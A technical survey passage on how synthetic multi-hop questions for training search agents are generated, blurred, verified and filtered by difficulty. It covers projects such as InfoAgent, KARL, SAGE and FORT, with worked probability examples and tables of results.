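*InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2025) blurs details more systematically. It builds a tree of entities from Wikipedia and blurs the facts about each entity in three stages. The first replaces names with generic descriptions, so "Albert Einstein" becomes "a famous physicist". The second loosens dates and numbers, turning "1992" into "early 1990s" and "42" into "around 40". In the third, a language model rewords each fact without changing its meaning, which makes the source page harder to find by searching for a phrase from the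 question.

The program then decides which of the blurred facts to use. For an entity v, it looks for a set of clues K that solves

minimize |q(K)|, subject to v ∉ p(K)

Here q(K) is the estimated set of entities that fit the clues, and p(K) is the set of candidates that a strong agent, such as o3 with a search tool, finds by a shallow search. The clues should fit as few entities as possible, but a shallow search must not find the right one. The rule treats ambiguity and searchability separately, although blurring a detail usually changes both. Its weak point is that q(K) can only be estimated, because no one can list every entity that fits a vague description.

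Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the finished questions may have more than one correct answer. To address this, they run o3 on each question several times and drop the questions it never solves. This removes many broken questions but keeps many ambiguous ones. If a question has two valid answers and o3 is equally likely to give either, it has a 94% chance of giving the reference answer at least once in four attempts.

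To compare their questions with those of earlier projects, they counted the tool calls in 800 trajectories from each set:

| Question set | Average tool calls | Median |
|---|---|---|
| InfoAgent | 20.3 | not reported |
| DeepDive | 9.5 | 8 |
| ASearcher | 5.4 | 1 |

ASearcher's median of one call is consistent with its printed examples, in which the remaining names lead directly to the answer. The comparison is not entirely even, because Zhang and colleagues used o3 for their own questions and ASearcher's, while the DeepDive trajectories appear to be the published ones, which came from a different model. The three sets also differ in their graphs and filters, so the counts do not show how much InfoAgent's blurring contributed.

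### When vagueness adds search

The composer example also shows when a vaguer date makes a search longer. Suppose the agent can list the composers who fit any one clue, and starts with the shortest list. About 60 composers fit an exact year of birth, 150 were blind and 200 had legal training, so the agent starts with the year. If the question gives only the decade, 600 composers fit the date, so the agent starts with the 150 blind composers instead and has two and a half times as many people to check.

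Widening the decade to a half-century doesn't make the search any harder. The agent still starts with the blind composers and finds about three others who trained as lawyers. But it can no longer rely on the date to tell them apart, so the chance of a unique answer falls from 84% to 41%.

But if no page lists blind composers or composers with legal training, the birth date may be the only practical place to start, since many reference works list people by year of birth. The agent must then check 60 names for an exact year, 600 for a decade and 3,000 for a half-century. A vaguer date makes the search longer, but it also makes a second correct answer more likely.

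A generator can reduce that risk by adding a clue that is hard to search for but easy to check. Suppose the composer's first name is a palindrome, like Hannah or Otto, and that this is true of 5% of the others. Adding this clue to the half-century cuts the expected number of other matches from 0.9 to 0.045 and raises the chance of a unique answer to 96%. The search stays long because the clue gives the agent no better place to start. A clue such as a rare prize would also make the answer unique, but the agent could start from the list of winners.

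Blurring is therefore most useful on the details an agent would otherwise search for first, and only until another clue becomes a quicker place to start. Details that only help confirm a candidate should stay precise. When a draft question by Deng and colleagues also fit an unrelated person, they changed "a certain European capital" to "the capital of a federal republic in Central Europe", which rules out most capitals without naming the city.

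## Checking questions and choosing their difficulty

A draft question may have a wrong reference answer, a second answer that also fits, or an answer that a model already knows. Even a sound question is no use for RL if the model in training always solves it or never does. Developers therefore put each draft through a series of filters, and they often discard more than half of what they generate.

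### With and without the evidence

*Iris* (2026), a report by the AllSpark team on two search agents, uses the same paired test that Du and colleagues had applied to OpenSeeker's questions six months earlier: a reference model must fail the question from memory and then answer it correctly with the evidence graph in front of it. If M is the model, q the question, G the graph and y the reference answer, the program keeps the question only when

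M(q) ≠ y and M(q | G) = y

| From memory | With the evidence | Likely explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model knows the answer | Drop |
| Right | Wrong | A lucky guess, or confusing evidence | Drop |
| Wrong | Right | The answer depends on the evidence | Keep |
| Wrong | Wrong | A wrong answer, a missing link or reasoning that is too hard | Drop |

The memory test alone would let most broken questions through, and the second test catches many of them.

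According to *Iris*, the second test also removes questions with more than one answer. But this test, like the similar check in *TRACE*, can detect another answer only if the evidence includes it.

The memory test is also lenient if the model gets only one attempt, as the formula suggests it does. A question that the model guesses correctly 30% of the time has a 70% chance of passing. If the model had to fail all eight attempts, as in K2-Horizon, the chance would be about 6%.

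*REDSearcher* describes a quick check that, unlike the previous two tests, involves a search. A program enters the whole question into a search engine and drops the question if the answer does not appear in the snippets of the top 50 results. This removes questions whose answers the web barely mentions. It probably also removes some of the best questions, since an answer several hops from the clues may share no wording with them. A strong agent then attempts each remaining question several times, and at least one attempt must succeed.

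### What ORBIT's checks cost

Thakur and colleagues built ORBIT without paying for any model or search service. Their program used DeepSeek's public chat website through an automated browser and took two to three months to write 44,100 question-answer pairs.

DeepSeek's model checked each answer against the clues, and a small Qwen model dropped the pairs with too little support. This left 27,100 pairs.

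A model may approve its own mistakes, so the second round used two other models. The program downloaded the pages that DeepSeek had cited, and the small Qwen model tried to answer the question from them. If its answer didn't match the reference answer, the larger gpt-oss-120b tried too. This left 19,790 pairs.

The researchers then checked between 400 and 500 of the rejected pairs themselves, with help from ChatGPT, and restored 210, or roughly half. If these were typical, about half of the pairs rejected in the second round, or 3,400, were good, which is a considerable loss for a project that spent months generating its questions.

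The second round also creates two chances for a model to agree with a wrong reference answer. Like the first round, it does not search for competing answers, since it uses only pages that DeepSeek cited in support of the reference answer.

Thakur and colleagues used RL to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mix of ORBIT and existing datasets. The model averaged 49.1% on seven benchmarks of fairly simple questions, compared with 44.8% for the same model trained on InfoSeek and 40.1% for a version trained with the Search-R1 recipe. The comparison is between whole question sets, so it does not show how much the verification contributed.

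### Looking for a second answer

A check for rivals has to start from the clues. The Attacker in *Marco DeepResearch* does this while the question is still taking shape. *SciLENS* (2026), which describes agents for scientific research, leaves it until the question is complete. For each question, a program picks four verifiers at random from a pool of twenty language models. Each verifier runs its own searches and judges whether the answer is correct and whether it is the only one. The rule for keeping a question q with answer a is

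keep(q, a) = ∏ 1[corr_m(q, a) and uniq_m(q, a)], over the four verifiers m

where 1[…] equals 1 if verifier m accepts the answer on both counts and 0 if not. A single objection makes the whole product zero.

Suppose a question has a rival answer and each of four verifiers has a 50% chance of finding it. If their searches were independent, all four would miss it only 6% of the time. But if each verifier also wrongly rejected 10% of good questions, the four together would reject 34% of them. Real verifiers tend to make the same mistakes, because they have read much of the same text and may use similar search tools. Four verifiers may therefore miss a rival answer almost as often as one does, although they will also reject fewer good questions than the calculation suggests.

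*CMASS* (2026), a suite of evaluation tasks for search agents, sets a stricter standard for evidence. For every plausible candidate that turns up, the auditor must either confirm it as an answer or cite a fact that shows which condition it fails. Failing to find a page about a candidate isn't enough to confirm or reject it. For example, if no source describes a blind composer's early career, the auditor can't assume that he never trained as a lawyer.

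Even this standard applies only to candidates that someone has found. For this reason, *REDSearcher*, which drops a question when its agent finds a plausible alternative answer, states that its check is not a formal guarantee. A program can list every candidate only in a closed collection, such as a database or a set of invented documents.

### Two thirds lost in Clearing the FoG

*Clearing the FoG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to query the Wikidata database instead of the web, and pairs each question with a formal query in SPARQL. Running the query lists every entity that fits the question, at least according to Wikidata.

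The program started from 20,000 seed entities. For each seed, the model Kimi-K2 wrote a one-hop question with the seed as its answer, and the program kept the question if its facts were in Wikidata and the query returned the seed. The program then lengthened the question up to twice, each time replacing a named entity with a smaller question about that entity, before a final set of checks.

| Stage | Questions entering | Questions kept | Rejected | Calls to Kimi-K2 |
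|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a seed question | 20,000 seeds | 14,400 | 28% | 20,000 |
| Expansion | 14,400 | 8,784 | 39% | 86,400 |
| Final composition and checks | 8,784 | 6,588 | 25% | 8,784 |
| Whole process | 20,000 seeds | 6,588 | 67% | 115,184 |

Each stage keeps more than half of its questions, but only about a third pass every stage (0.72 × 0.61 × 0.75 ≈ 0.33). Each question in the final set took about 17.5 model calls to produce, and three quarters of those calls were for expansion.

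Sun and colleagues prove that expansion preserves the intended answer, but each replacement can also allow other answers, as with WebShaper's layers. One of the final checks therefore runs the full query and rejects the question if it returns more answers than a set limit. This limit can be higher than one, so a question can pass with several answers.

Another check rejects questions with redundant clues. A question fails if some of its named entities alone give as short a list of answers as all of them together. To save time, the program tests only the shortest path from each entity to the answer. On 200 questions, this shortcut missed a redundant clue in 1.5% of cases and used about a tenth as many queries as an exhaustive test.

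The resulting questions are short. About 35% have one hop, 40% have two and 25% have three. Longer questions would probably be discarded more often, because each additional link can fail. If each link had a 90% chance of passing, 73% of three-hop questions would pass but only 43% of eight-hop ones.

The questions were still useful for SFT. Training on 6,588 synthetic questions gave scores 2.5 to 3.7 points higher on three benchmarks than training on the same number of existing questions written for such tests.

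### Why unanimous groups teach nothing

For SFT, a valid question is useful if the teacher can solve it. For RL, what matters is how often the model in training can solve it. GRPO gives each of the K rollouts in a group an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the choices in it. Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, write it as

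Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout then gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ 1.7, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43 ≈ −0.6.

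If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

How often this happens depends on the pass rate p. If the rollouts are independent, the chance that all K are correct is pᴷ and the chance that all are wrong is (1 − p)ᴷ. A group of eight is therefore mixed with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Pass rate | Mixed, 4 rollouts | Mixed, 8 rollouts | Mixed, 16 rollouts |
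|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 25% | 68% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The figures are symmetrical, so a question with a pass rate of 95% gives mixed groups as rarely as one with 5%. At a pass rate of 1%, it takes about 13 groups of eight on average, or 104 rollouts, to get one mixed group. When each rollout includes dozens of searches, few projects can run that many.

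### KARL removes both extremes

*KARL* (2026) describes how Databricks trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, to search fixed document collections. To draft questions in the style of BrowseComp-Plus, the model received four example questions and ten documents, searched the collection for up to 60 steps, and proposed eight question-answer pairs. It then attempted each question eight times, with up to 200 steps per attempt.

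The program dropped every question that the model answered correctly in all eight attempts or in none. KARL's training method, OAPL, is not GRPO, but unanimous groups are no more useful to it. For each rollout, OAPL aims to change the probability of the recorded choices until

β ln(new probability / old probability) = r − V

where β controls how far the model may move and V is an estimate of the best achievable reward on the question:

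V = β ln( (1/K) Σ exp(rᵢ/β) )

If all the rewards are the same, V equals that reward and the right-hand side of the first equation is zero, so the target is to keep the model's probabilities unchanged.

Filtering by pass rate can keep ambiguous questions. If a question has two valid answers that are equally easy to find, but only one is the reference answer, even a perfect agent has a pass rate of 50%, so the question looks ideal for RL. *KARL* adds a second filter to catch such cases. Another language model reads the question, the reference answer and the final response from each attempt, then drops questions that seem ambiguous or have the wrong reference answer. Because this model sees what the failed attempts found, it may catch valid answers that the question's author missed.

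After filtering, 1,218 questions of this type remained for the first round of training and 1,336 for the second. RL on this type alone raised the model's BrowseComp-Plus score from 44.7% to 59.6%, without SFT on a stronger teacher's searches. The training questions used the same document collection as the test, which may have contributed to the gain.

### SAGE revises the drafts

In SAGE, Xu and colleagues give a generator a document and a target of three to seven searches. The generator explores Wikipedia and writes a question, which a search agent attempts four times. The question counts as correct if at least one attempt reaches the reference answer, and as hard enough if even the shortest successful attempt takes the target number of searches. A draft that fails these checks may need only a small change.

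If a draft fails either check, the generator receives its own trajectory and the search agent's, including the passages they retrieved, and revises the question. Suppose the question was meant to require two searches, one for a museum's architect and one for her birthplace, but the agent found both facts on one page. The generator can use the agent's trajectory to identify the problem and pick a fact that appears on a different page.

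Xu and colleagues compared this with discarding each failed draft and writing a new one. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL on 20,000 questions from each round of revision.

| Rounds | Passed, with revision | Passed, with new drafts | Trained agent, SAGE test | MuSiQue | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 18% | 33.6% | 18.7% | 29.0% |
| 1 | 31% | 27% | 33.6% | 19.5% | 29.3% |
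| 2 | 42% | 38% | 38.1% | 22.3% | 32.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 47% | 34.1% | 20.9% | 28.1% |

Three rounds of revision raised the share of passing questions from 18% to 50%. Writing new drafts instead raised it to 47%, so most of the improvement came from trying again. Revision had a larger advantage for questions meant to require more searches.

The third round's questions were the hardest, but training on them produced a worse agent than training on the second round's. Xu and colleagues conclude that greater difficulty alone does not make training data better. The evidence is modest because the drop on FRAMES is about 13 of 300 questions, and another training run might rank the rounds differently. Xu and colleagues also used PPO, an RL algorithm that usually compares rewards with a separate network's prediction rather than a group average, so unanimous groups cannot explain the drop in the same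 way.

Training on SAGE's second-round questions worked better than training on older datasets. The same model scored 38.1% on the SAGE test and 32.3% on FRAMES when trained on SAGE's questions, compared with 29.6% and 25.0% when trained on MuSiQue's. The SAGE test favors SAGE's training questions because the same generator produced both, but people wrote the questions in FRAMES.

### Filling the batch

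Even when questions are filtered before training, training can still produce unanimous groups, in which every attempt at a question succeeds or every attempt fails. DAPO, an RL method developed for mathematics, discards these groups and draws new questions until the batch is full. Li and colleagues argue that this is slow for search agents. If 12 groups in a batch of 32 are unanimous, DAPO has to run at least 12 more questions, and more still if any of those also produce unanimous groups. Each extra round lasts until its slowest searches finish.

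Before training, WebSailor's alternative, DUPO (Duplicating Sampling Policy Optimization), removes questions that the model already solves every time. During training, it fills the gaps in a batch with copies of questions that some rollouts solved and others failed. In the example, 12 of the 20 useful questions would appear twice. Copying requires no further searching, but it adds no information and gives the repeated questions double weight.

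Coelho and colleagues start with a pool of 10,000 synthetic questions. At each step, their method draws 64 questions and runs four rollouts on each. It uses up to 32 questions with mixed results for the training update and removes them from the pool. It returns the rest, including those with the same result in all four rollouts, and may draw them again when the model has changed.

The experiments used two Qwen models that had already been supervised fine-tuned on 6,300 trajectories from GPT-4.1-mini. Every RL method got the same budget of about 84,500 rollouts. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

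| Model | After SFT | GRPO, 32 questions per step | 64 per step, no recycling | 64 per step, recycling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 55.2% | 64.9% | 64.1% | 66.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 64.1% | 68.7% | 69.7% | 71.3% |

Recycling added 1.1 points over GRPO for the smaller model and 2.6 for the larger one. The standard errors are about 0.2 points, but they seem to come from testing each trained model several times, which would leave out differences between training runs. The benchmarks are much easier than BrowseComp, where questions on which every attempt fails would be far more common.

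By the end of training, about three quarters of the questions used in each update had earlier given unanimous results. Coelho and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to solve some questions it used to fail and starting to sometimes fail others it used to solve. Questions it used to solve made up about 40% of those that went from unanimous to mixed results. In mathematics, by contrast, earlier research found that unanimous problems tend to stay unanimous from one pass through the data to the next.

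Chance also affects whether a group is unanimous or mixed. A question with a steady pass rate of 80% gives a unanimous group of four attempts about 41% of the time. If it goes back into the pool, it has a 59% chance of giving a mixed group on the next draw, even if the model hasn't changed. Coelho and colleagues found that groups of four led to 17% more recoveries of failed questions than groups of eight, and 23% more recoveries of solved ones. The final scores were the same, so the smaller groups were the better choice because they needed half as many attempts per question.

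### Broken or only difficult

If every attempt at a question fails, the question may be broken or very hard. *SearchArt* lists the possible faults as a wrong reference answer, missing evidence, ambiguity and a second answer. Broken and very hard questions can both have a success rate of zero, so a filter that drops unsolved questions also drops the hardest valid ones.

A hypothetical set of 1,000 draft questions shows how large this loss can be. Suppose 200 are broken, so no attempt will ever match their reference answers, and the other 800 are valid but vary in difficulty. A filter removes every question with no success in eight attempts.

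| Questions | Number | Chance of no success in 8 attempts | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 200 | 100% | 200 |
| Valid, pass rate 50% | 300 | 0.4% | 1 |
| Valid, pass rate 10% | 300 | 43% | 129 |
| Valid, pass rate 1% | 200 | 92% | 185 |

The filter removes all the broken questions, but 315 of the 515 questions it removes are valid. Running another 24 attempts on each removed question would take more than 12,000 rollouts and recover about 160 of the valid ones. Most of the questions with a pass rate of 1% would still be missing.

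Losing the questions this model almost never solves may hardly affect it, since they rarely give mixed groups. But a stronger model, or the same model later in training, could learn from them.

Real filters appear to discard many valid questions. Xu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify why the search agent had failed to answer first-draft questions correctly. It attributed 54% of the failures to the agent's retrieval, 20% to the agent's other errors, 19% to the generator's mistakes, and 7% to ambiguous questions. By this count, about three quarters of the discarded questions were sound. The exact shares are uncertain, though, because Gemini had also produced the trajectories it classified.

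The other result comes from *KARL*, which left out of its training set the questions that the model failed in all 16 attempts before training. After RL on other questions, the model solved 37.2% of them at least some of the time. Those questions were evidently solvable, at least in the sense that an agent could reach the reference answer. Some of the change may be luck, because a question the model solves 5% of the time has a 44% chance of going unsolved in 16 attempts and a 56% chance of being solved at least once in the next 16. The remaining 62.8% could be broken or still too hard.

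Running the same model more times can help distinguish a hard question from a broken one, but it takes a lot of compute. Giving the model the evidence, as in the paired test from *Iris*, takes less. If the model then gives the reference answer, the question is probably hard to search for rather than broken, although another valid answer could still exist. The pattern of wrong answers also helps: if seven of eight attempts agree on a different answer, the reference answer is worth rechecking, whereas eight unrelated guesses suggest that the search is difficult.

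Recycling avoids throwing away hard questions too early, but it can also keep broken ones. If no attempt matches a broken question's reference answer, the question never gives a mixed group, so it stays in the pool and uses up rollouts each time the program draws it. For the smaller model of Coelho and colleagues, unsolved questions remained a dominant part of the questions drawn throughout training. Recycling therefore works best after a thorough check for validity.

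A question's pass rate changes as the model learns, so the AllSpark team recalculate difficulty as they alternate between RL and SFT. After each round of RL, they select questions that the current model solved in at least one rollout but no more than half. For each question, they keep the shortest successful rollout that has a minimum number of tool calls, and they use these rollouts for the next round of SFT. As the model improves, easier questions move above the 50% limit and some that it used to fail become eligible. The team treat a shortage of eligible questions as a sign to stop. Their agents scored 82.2% and 88.6% on BrowseComp, but these scores are weak evidence of how well the selection method works, because the agents also trained on other question sets and clear their context window during long searches.

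*KARL*, from Databricks, instead used new questions in its second round. The improved model generated and attempted them, which reset the pass rates. *KARL* also raised the passing score from 0.6 to 0.7 for biomedical questions, which are scored by the share of expected points that a report covers. The median attempt at the questions modeled on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 50 steps in the first round to 20 in the second. *KARL* interprets this as more efficient searching, but some of the new questions may have been easier.

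## Shortcuts in questions that look hard

An agent can search for a long time on a question that needs only a short search. Deng and colleagues gave OpenSeeker's questions to a strong search agent, which made an average of 50.2 search calls in its successful attempts. The correct answer first appeared, on average, at round 2.5. A round is one turn of the agent's loop and may include several calls. The agent did most of its searching after the answer appeared, either to check it or because the agent had not recognized it.

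OpenSeeker takes every clue from the answer's own page or a page it links to, so a search for any clue might find the answer. This probably explains why the answer appears early.

Deng and colleagues built a question generator called FORT to remove such shortcuts, and trained an agent, FORT-Searcher, on its questions. Their paper first appeared in June 2026. A later revision replaced many of the experiments, so some measurements exist in two versions.

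### The cheapest route to the answer

An identifying clue set is any group of clues that only the correct answer satisfies. With Ans again giving the candidates that fit a set of clues, and y* the correct answer, a group P is identifying when

Ans(P) = {y*}

All the clues in a sound question form one such set, but smaller sets often exist too. An invented question asks for an observatory and gives six clues:

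1. It opened in the 1890s.
2. Its first director had trained as a priest.
3. The director's brother designed a railway station.
4. Its telescope came from a workshop that later moved to another city.
5. An asteroid discovered there has the name of an opera character.
6. The building is now a music school.

If only one former observatory is now a music school, the sixth clue is an identifying set by itself. The agent could find the answer with a single query about observatories that became music schools, without using the clues about the priest, the brother or the opera.

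Deng and colleagues judge a question by its cheapest route. For an identifying set P, let Q(P) be the smallest number of search steps that can confirm that the answer satisfies every clue in P. The cheapest route is then

Q* = min Q(P), over all identifying clue sets P

Q* is 1 for the observatory, even if the generator collected the six facts from six different pages. Treewidth and necessary depth describe how a generator connected its facts, but Q* also depends on which pages a search tool can return.

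Adding a clue to a question that already has a unique answer can therefore never raise Q*. Every set of clues that identified the answer still does, so the easiest route remains available, and the new clue may open an easier one. Six clues form 63 possible sets, and ten form 1,023. To make a question hard, a generator has to make every set that identifies the answer hard to search. Replacing a name with a description, however, can lengthen the easiest route, because it removes something the agent could have searched for.

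Q* also sets a minimum on the amount of searching. Imagine a solver that knows nothing in advance, never guesses, and can only search for names and values it has already read. It may answer only when the evidence leaves a single candidate. By then it must have confirmed all the clues in some identifying set, and no such set takes fewer than Q* steps. If D is the lowest number of searches such a solver can expect to need,

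D ≥ Q*

Q(P) has a minimum of its own:

Q(P) ≥ max(M(P), dep(P))

M(P) is the fewest search steps that together provide evidence for every clue in P, ignoring whether the agent could have written the queries yet. The other quantity, dep(P), is the number of steps that must run in sequence because each needs a name or value from the one before.

Suppose the question about the observatory leaves out the sixth clue, and the smallest identifying set is now the priest, the brother and the asteroid. If the evidence is on three separate pages, M is 3. If the agent can't look for the brother until it knows the director's name, dep is 2, and the route takes at least three steps. But a local history page might mention all three facts, which would reduce M to 1. If a query using the question's words finds that page, dep is also 1, and one query is again enough to answer the question.

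A high Q* guarantees a long search only if the solver neither knows nor guesses the answer. A low Q* means that a quick route exists, but an agent may try several other clues before the useful one. Nobody can calculate Q* for the open web, because that would require a list of every candidate and every page. Deng and colleagues use the theory to decide what FORT should control, then measure real searches to see whether it worked.

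### Four ways to skip the search

One page may cover several clues, as the local history page does. To prevent this, FORT collects facts from Wikidata, ordinary web pages, structured databases, Google Scholar and Google Maps, and takes different web facts from different pages where it can. It also derives facts that a single page is unlikely to state. In one of the paper's examples, FORT takes the cast list of a work, looks up each actor's awards separately, and produces the clue that the work features at least two winners of a certain award. In another, it compares two birth years to say how much older someone's advisor is. An agent has to gather the underlying facts before it can check such a clue.

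A single clue may also be so specific that it identifies the answer by itself. In the paper's example, "depicts humans living inside a simulated reality created by machines" is enough to identify *The Matrix*, while "is an English-language science fiction film" fits thousands of other films. FORT favors general facts, so each question needs more of them to identify the answer.

FORT only partly avoids specific clues. In the paper's first version, GPT-5.5 examined 200 successful trajectories on FORT questions and judged that 40.2% of the clues left only one or two plausible candidates when searched. The share was higher for existing datasets. Some clues may have seemed more specific than they were because the agent had already used other clues to narrow the candidates.

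The third risk is wording that an agent can search for directly. One of FORT's draft questions asked who directed a film and described its plot, length and composer. It added that in the year the film was released, the Soviet Union shot down a target that had come from a place with four runways. The target is probably Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which left New York's Kennedy airport in 1983. The question described the film's length as a three-digit number of minutes whose digits add up to 10, and once the agent knew the year, this clue left only one candidate.

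The repaired question attributes the shooting to "a certain country during the Cold War" and mentions only an international airport. The clue about the film's length is now that its digits add up to a multiple of five, which allows 16 lengths between 100 and 180 minutes instead of 8. The agent can no longer find the year as easily and has to rely more on the plot and the composer. But the aviation clue now fits many years, so it also rules out fewer other films.

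FORT withholds names and blurs values. Where it can, it also starts from a small cycle of Wikidata facts, because a question can describe the entities in a cycle by their relations to one another without naming each one.

Finally, the agent may know the answer from memory. If it remembers the observatory's name, it can go straight to checking it, even when the evidence is scattered and the clues are vague. FORT therefore starts from rare Wikidata entities, preferably ones without an English Wikipedia page, and runs a quick search to check that enough evidence exists elsewhere. It applies the same standard of rarity to every model, whereas the JD.com study tested what each teacher knew.

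### Measuring when the answer appears

Deng and colleagues measure shortcuts in successful trajectories in three ways. The first is the average number of search calls. The second is the point at which the answer first appears, either in the tool's output or in the agent's own text:

T = min(T_tool, T_model)

The third is the share of trajectories in which the agent names the answer before any search result contains it (T_model < T_tool).

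Suppose an agent receives in round 3 a list that includes the observatory, mentions it in round 9, and gives its final answer in round 20. The answer first appears in round 3. If the agent had proposed the observatory in round 2, the answer would first appear in round 2, and the trajectory would count toward the third measure.

For the paper's first version, Deng and colleagues ran the same agent on 200 random questions from each of several datasets. The table shows five of the datasets.

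| Questions | Answer first appears | Search calls | Answer named before evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek | 5.7 | 20.6 | 2.0% |
| OpenSeeker | 9.3 | 84.7 | 31.9% |
| DeepDive | 15.5 | 47.7 | 7.4% |
| REDSearcher | 18.7 | 92.1 | 11.8% |
| FORT | 46.9 | 141.0 | 11.0% |

The answer appeared much later on FORT's questions than on any of the others. But if the first two columns use the same unit, as the first version seems to assume, it appeared about a third of the way through the search on both FORT's and DeepDive's questions. FORT made the whole search longer, but most calls still came after the answer had appeared.

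An answer can appear early in the search results without the agent taking a shortcut. A name counts as having appeared even if it is one of 300 in a list and the agent has no reason to notice it. A common answer such as "France" might also appear in the first results by chance. OpenSeeker's result is harder to explain this way, because in almost a third of its successful attempts the agent named the answer before seeing it.

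Human reviewers checked how well the measure detects agents naming an answer before finding evidence for it. They confirmed this behavior in 89 of 100 flagged trajectories and also found it in 3 of 100 unflagged ones. If those rates apply generally, a measured rate of 12.7% corresponds to a true rate of about 13.9%. An agent that recognizes the answer but doesn't write it down would still go undetected.

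The measurements also depend heavily on how the searches are run. Between the first version and the revision, OpenSeeker's averages fell from 84.7 to 50.2 for calls and from 9.3 to 2.5 for first appearance. FORT's averages, measured on a larger set of questions in the revision, fell from 141.0 to 92.3 and from 46.9 to 16.1. The revision counts search calls and rounds separately, which may explain some of the change in first appearance. A more capable solver or a better search tool could also shorten the search on the same questions.

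### Repairing drafts

FORT's last stage gives each draft question to a strong search agent. The program accepts the question if the agent answers correctly, makes enough search calls, reaches the answer late enough, and does not name it before finding evidence. If the agent succeeds too quickly, the program looks for the clue that allowed the shortcut and replaces it or makes it vaguer. If the agent fails, the program treats the question as too vague and adds detail or removes an ambiguous fact.

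In the first version, repair raised the average number of calls on drafts with shortcuts from 33.9 to 82.7 and moved the answer's first appearance from 12.4 to 31.4. Drafts that the agent had failed to solve took 123.0 calls after repair. These results partly follow from the method, since the program repairs drafts to do well on the same measures.

In an audit for the revision, three annotators with graduate-level research training checked whether the questions were still valid. They examined each question with its answer and supporting evidence, without knowing whether the question had been repaired.

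| Draft | Version | Correct answer | Supported by sources | Only one answer | Clear wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted at once | Final | 96% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Had a shortcut | Before repair | 98% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Had a shortcut | After repair | 94% | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| Unsolved | Before repair | 88% | 86% | 72% | 74% |
| Unsolved | After repair | 94% | 92% | 90% | 88% |

Each repaired group contained 50 questions, so one question equals two percentage points. Removing shortcuts made three more questions unclear and gave two more a second answer. These differences are small, but they fit the expectation that vaguer clues match more candidates. Repairing the unsolved drafts, by contrast, raised the number with a single answer from 36 to 45.

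The audit also suggests that dropping every unsolved question would discard many sound ones. Before repair, 88% of the unsolved drafts had a correct reference answer and 72% had only one answer. But the sample contains only drafts that FORT later repaired successfully, so it probably leaves out the worst. The annotators may also have missed some second answers, because they started from the reference answer and the evidence for it.

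### What each control contributes

The revision tests three of FORT's controls by removing one at a time and running a strong agent on 3,000 questions for each version.

| Version of FORT | Agent's accuracy | Search calls | Answer first appears (round) | Answer named before evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All controls | 64.2% | 92.3 | 16.1 | 12.7% |
| Without rare starting entities | 72.0% | 76.4 | 13.0 | 15.3% |
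| Without derived facts | 67.3% | 78.6 | 14.2 | 13.7% |
| Without blurring | 78.8% | 72.7 | 9.3 | 14.8% |

Blurring had the largest effect on accuracy, the number of calls and when the answer appeared. Blurring can lower accuracy by allowing other valid answers, as in the composer example. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation here, because the answer also appeared later in the attempts that succeeded.

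Deng and colleagues argue that each control addresses the shortcut it was designed for, but the evidence is mixed. As expected, removing rare entities most increased the share of answers named before evidence was found, but removing blurring increased it almost as much. They also emphasize that removing derived facts lowered the number of calls, but that removal had the smallest effect of the three on every measure in the table.

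For the first version, they had instead removed six controls one after another, without restoring any: cycles, rare entities, derived facts, varied sources, general clues and finally blurring. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 81.6%, average calls fell from 141.9 to 43.7, and the answer's first appearance moved from 46.5 to 11.8. Removing blurring accounted for about two thirds of the change in first appearance.

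Removing controls in sequence can't establish a fixed contribution for each one, because the effect of removing one may depend on which others are already gone. Blurring also had the largest effect in the isolated test, so its importance isn't due only to coming last in the sequence.

Both experiments measured search length only in successful attempts. As the questions become easier, the agent solves more of them, so each average covers a different selection of questions. In the first version, the average for the full method came from fewer than a third of its questions. The excluded attempts might have been much longer, or their questions might have been faulty.

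### Training on later answers

To test whether later discovery makes better training data, Deng and colleagues ran SFT on sets of 3,000 trajectories. With trajectories from existing datasets, raising their average length from 30 to 100 calls increased the trained model's BrowseComp score from 55.7% to 60.7%. Training on FORT trajectories, also averaging 100 calls, gave 63.9%.

Longer searches thus brought a gain of 5.0 points, and FORT added 3.2 points at the same search length, or about 40 of the full benchmark's 1,266 questions. The models ran on BrowseComp only once, and each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points from chance variation. This comparison therefore suggests that FORT has a lead, but is not enough on its own to establish it.

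The first version included a similar SFT experiment with 12,000 trajectories per set. It also tested the models on BrowseComp-ZH, which has 289 questions in Chinese.

| Training data | Search calls | Answer first appears | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 40 | 9.4 | 47.1% | 54.9% |
| Existing datasets | 85 | 16.0 | 48.4% | 54.6% |
| Existing datasets | 140 | 22.3 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
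| FORT | 140 | 47.0 | 52.9% | 60.3% |

At equal length, FORT led by 3.4 points on BrowseComp, close to the 3.2 in the revision, and by 2.2 points on BrowseComp-ZH. Because the two experiments agree, the lead is less likely to be due to chance. Length mattered less this time, as increasing it from 40 to 140 calls added only 2.4 points on BrowseComp.

The datasets still differ in other ways when the number of calls is matched. FORT also uses rarer entities and a wider range of sources, and its questions may be more like the test questions. Deng and colleagues describe BrowseComp as mostly asking for obscure entities from indirect clues and ranges, a description that also fits FORT's questions well. A model could benefit from practicing that format even if shortcuts made no difference.

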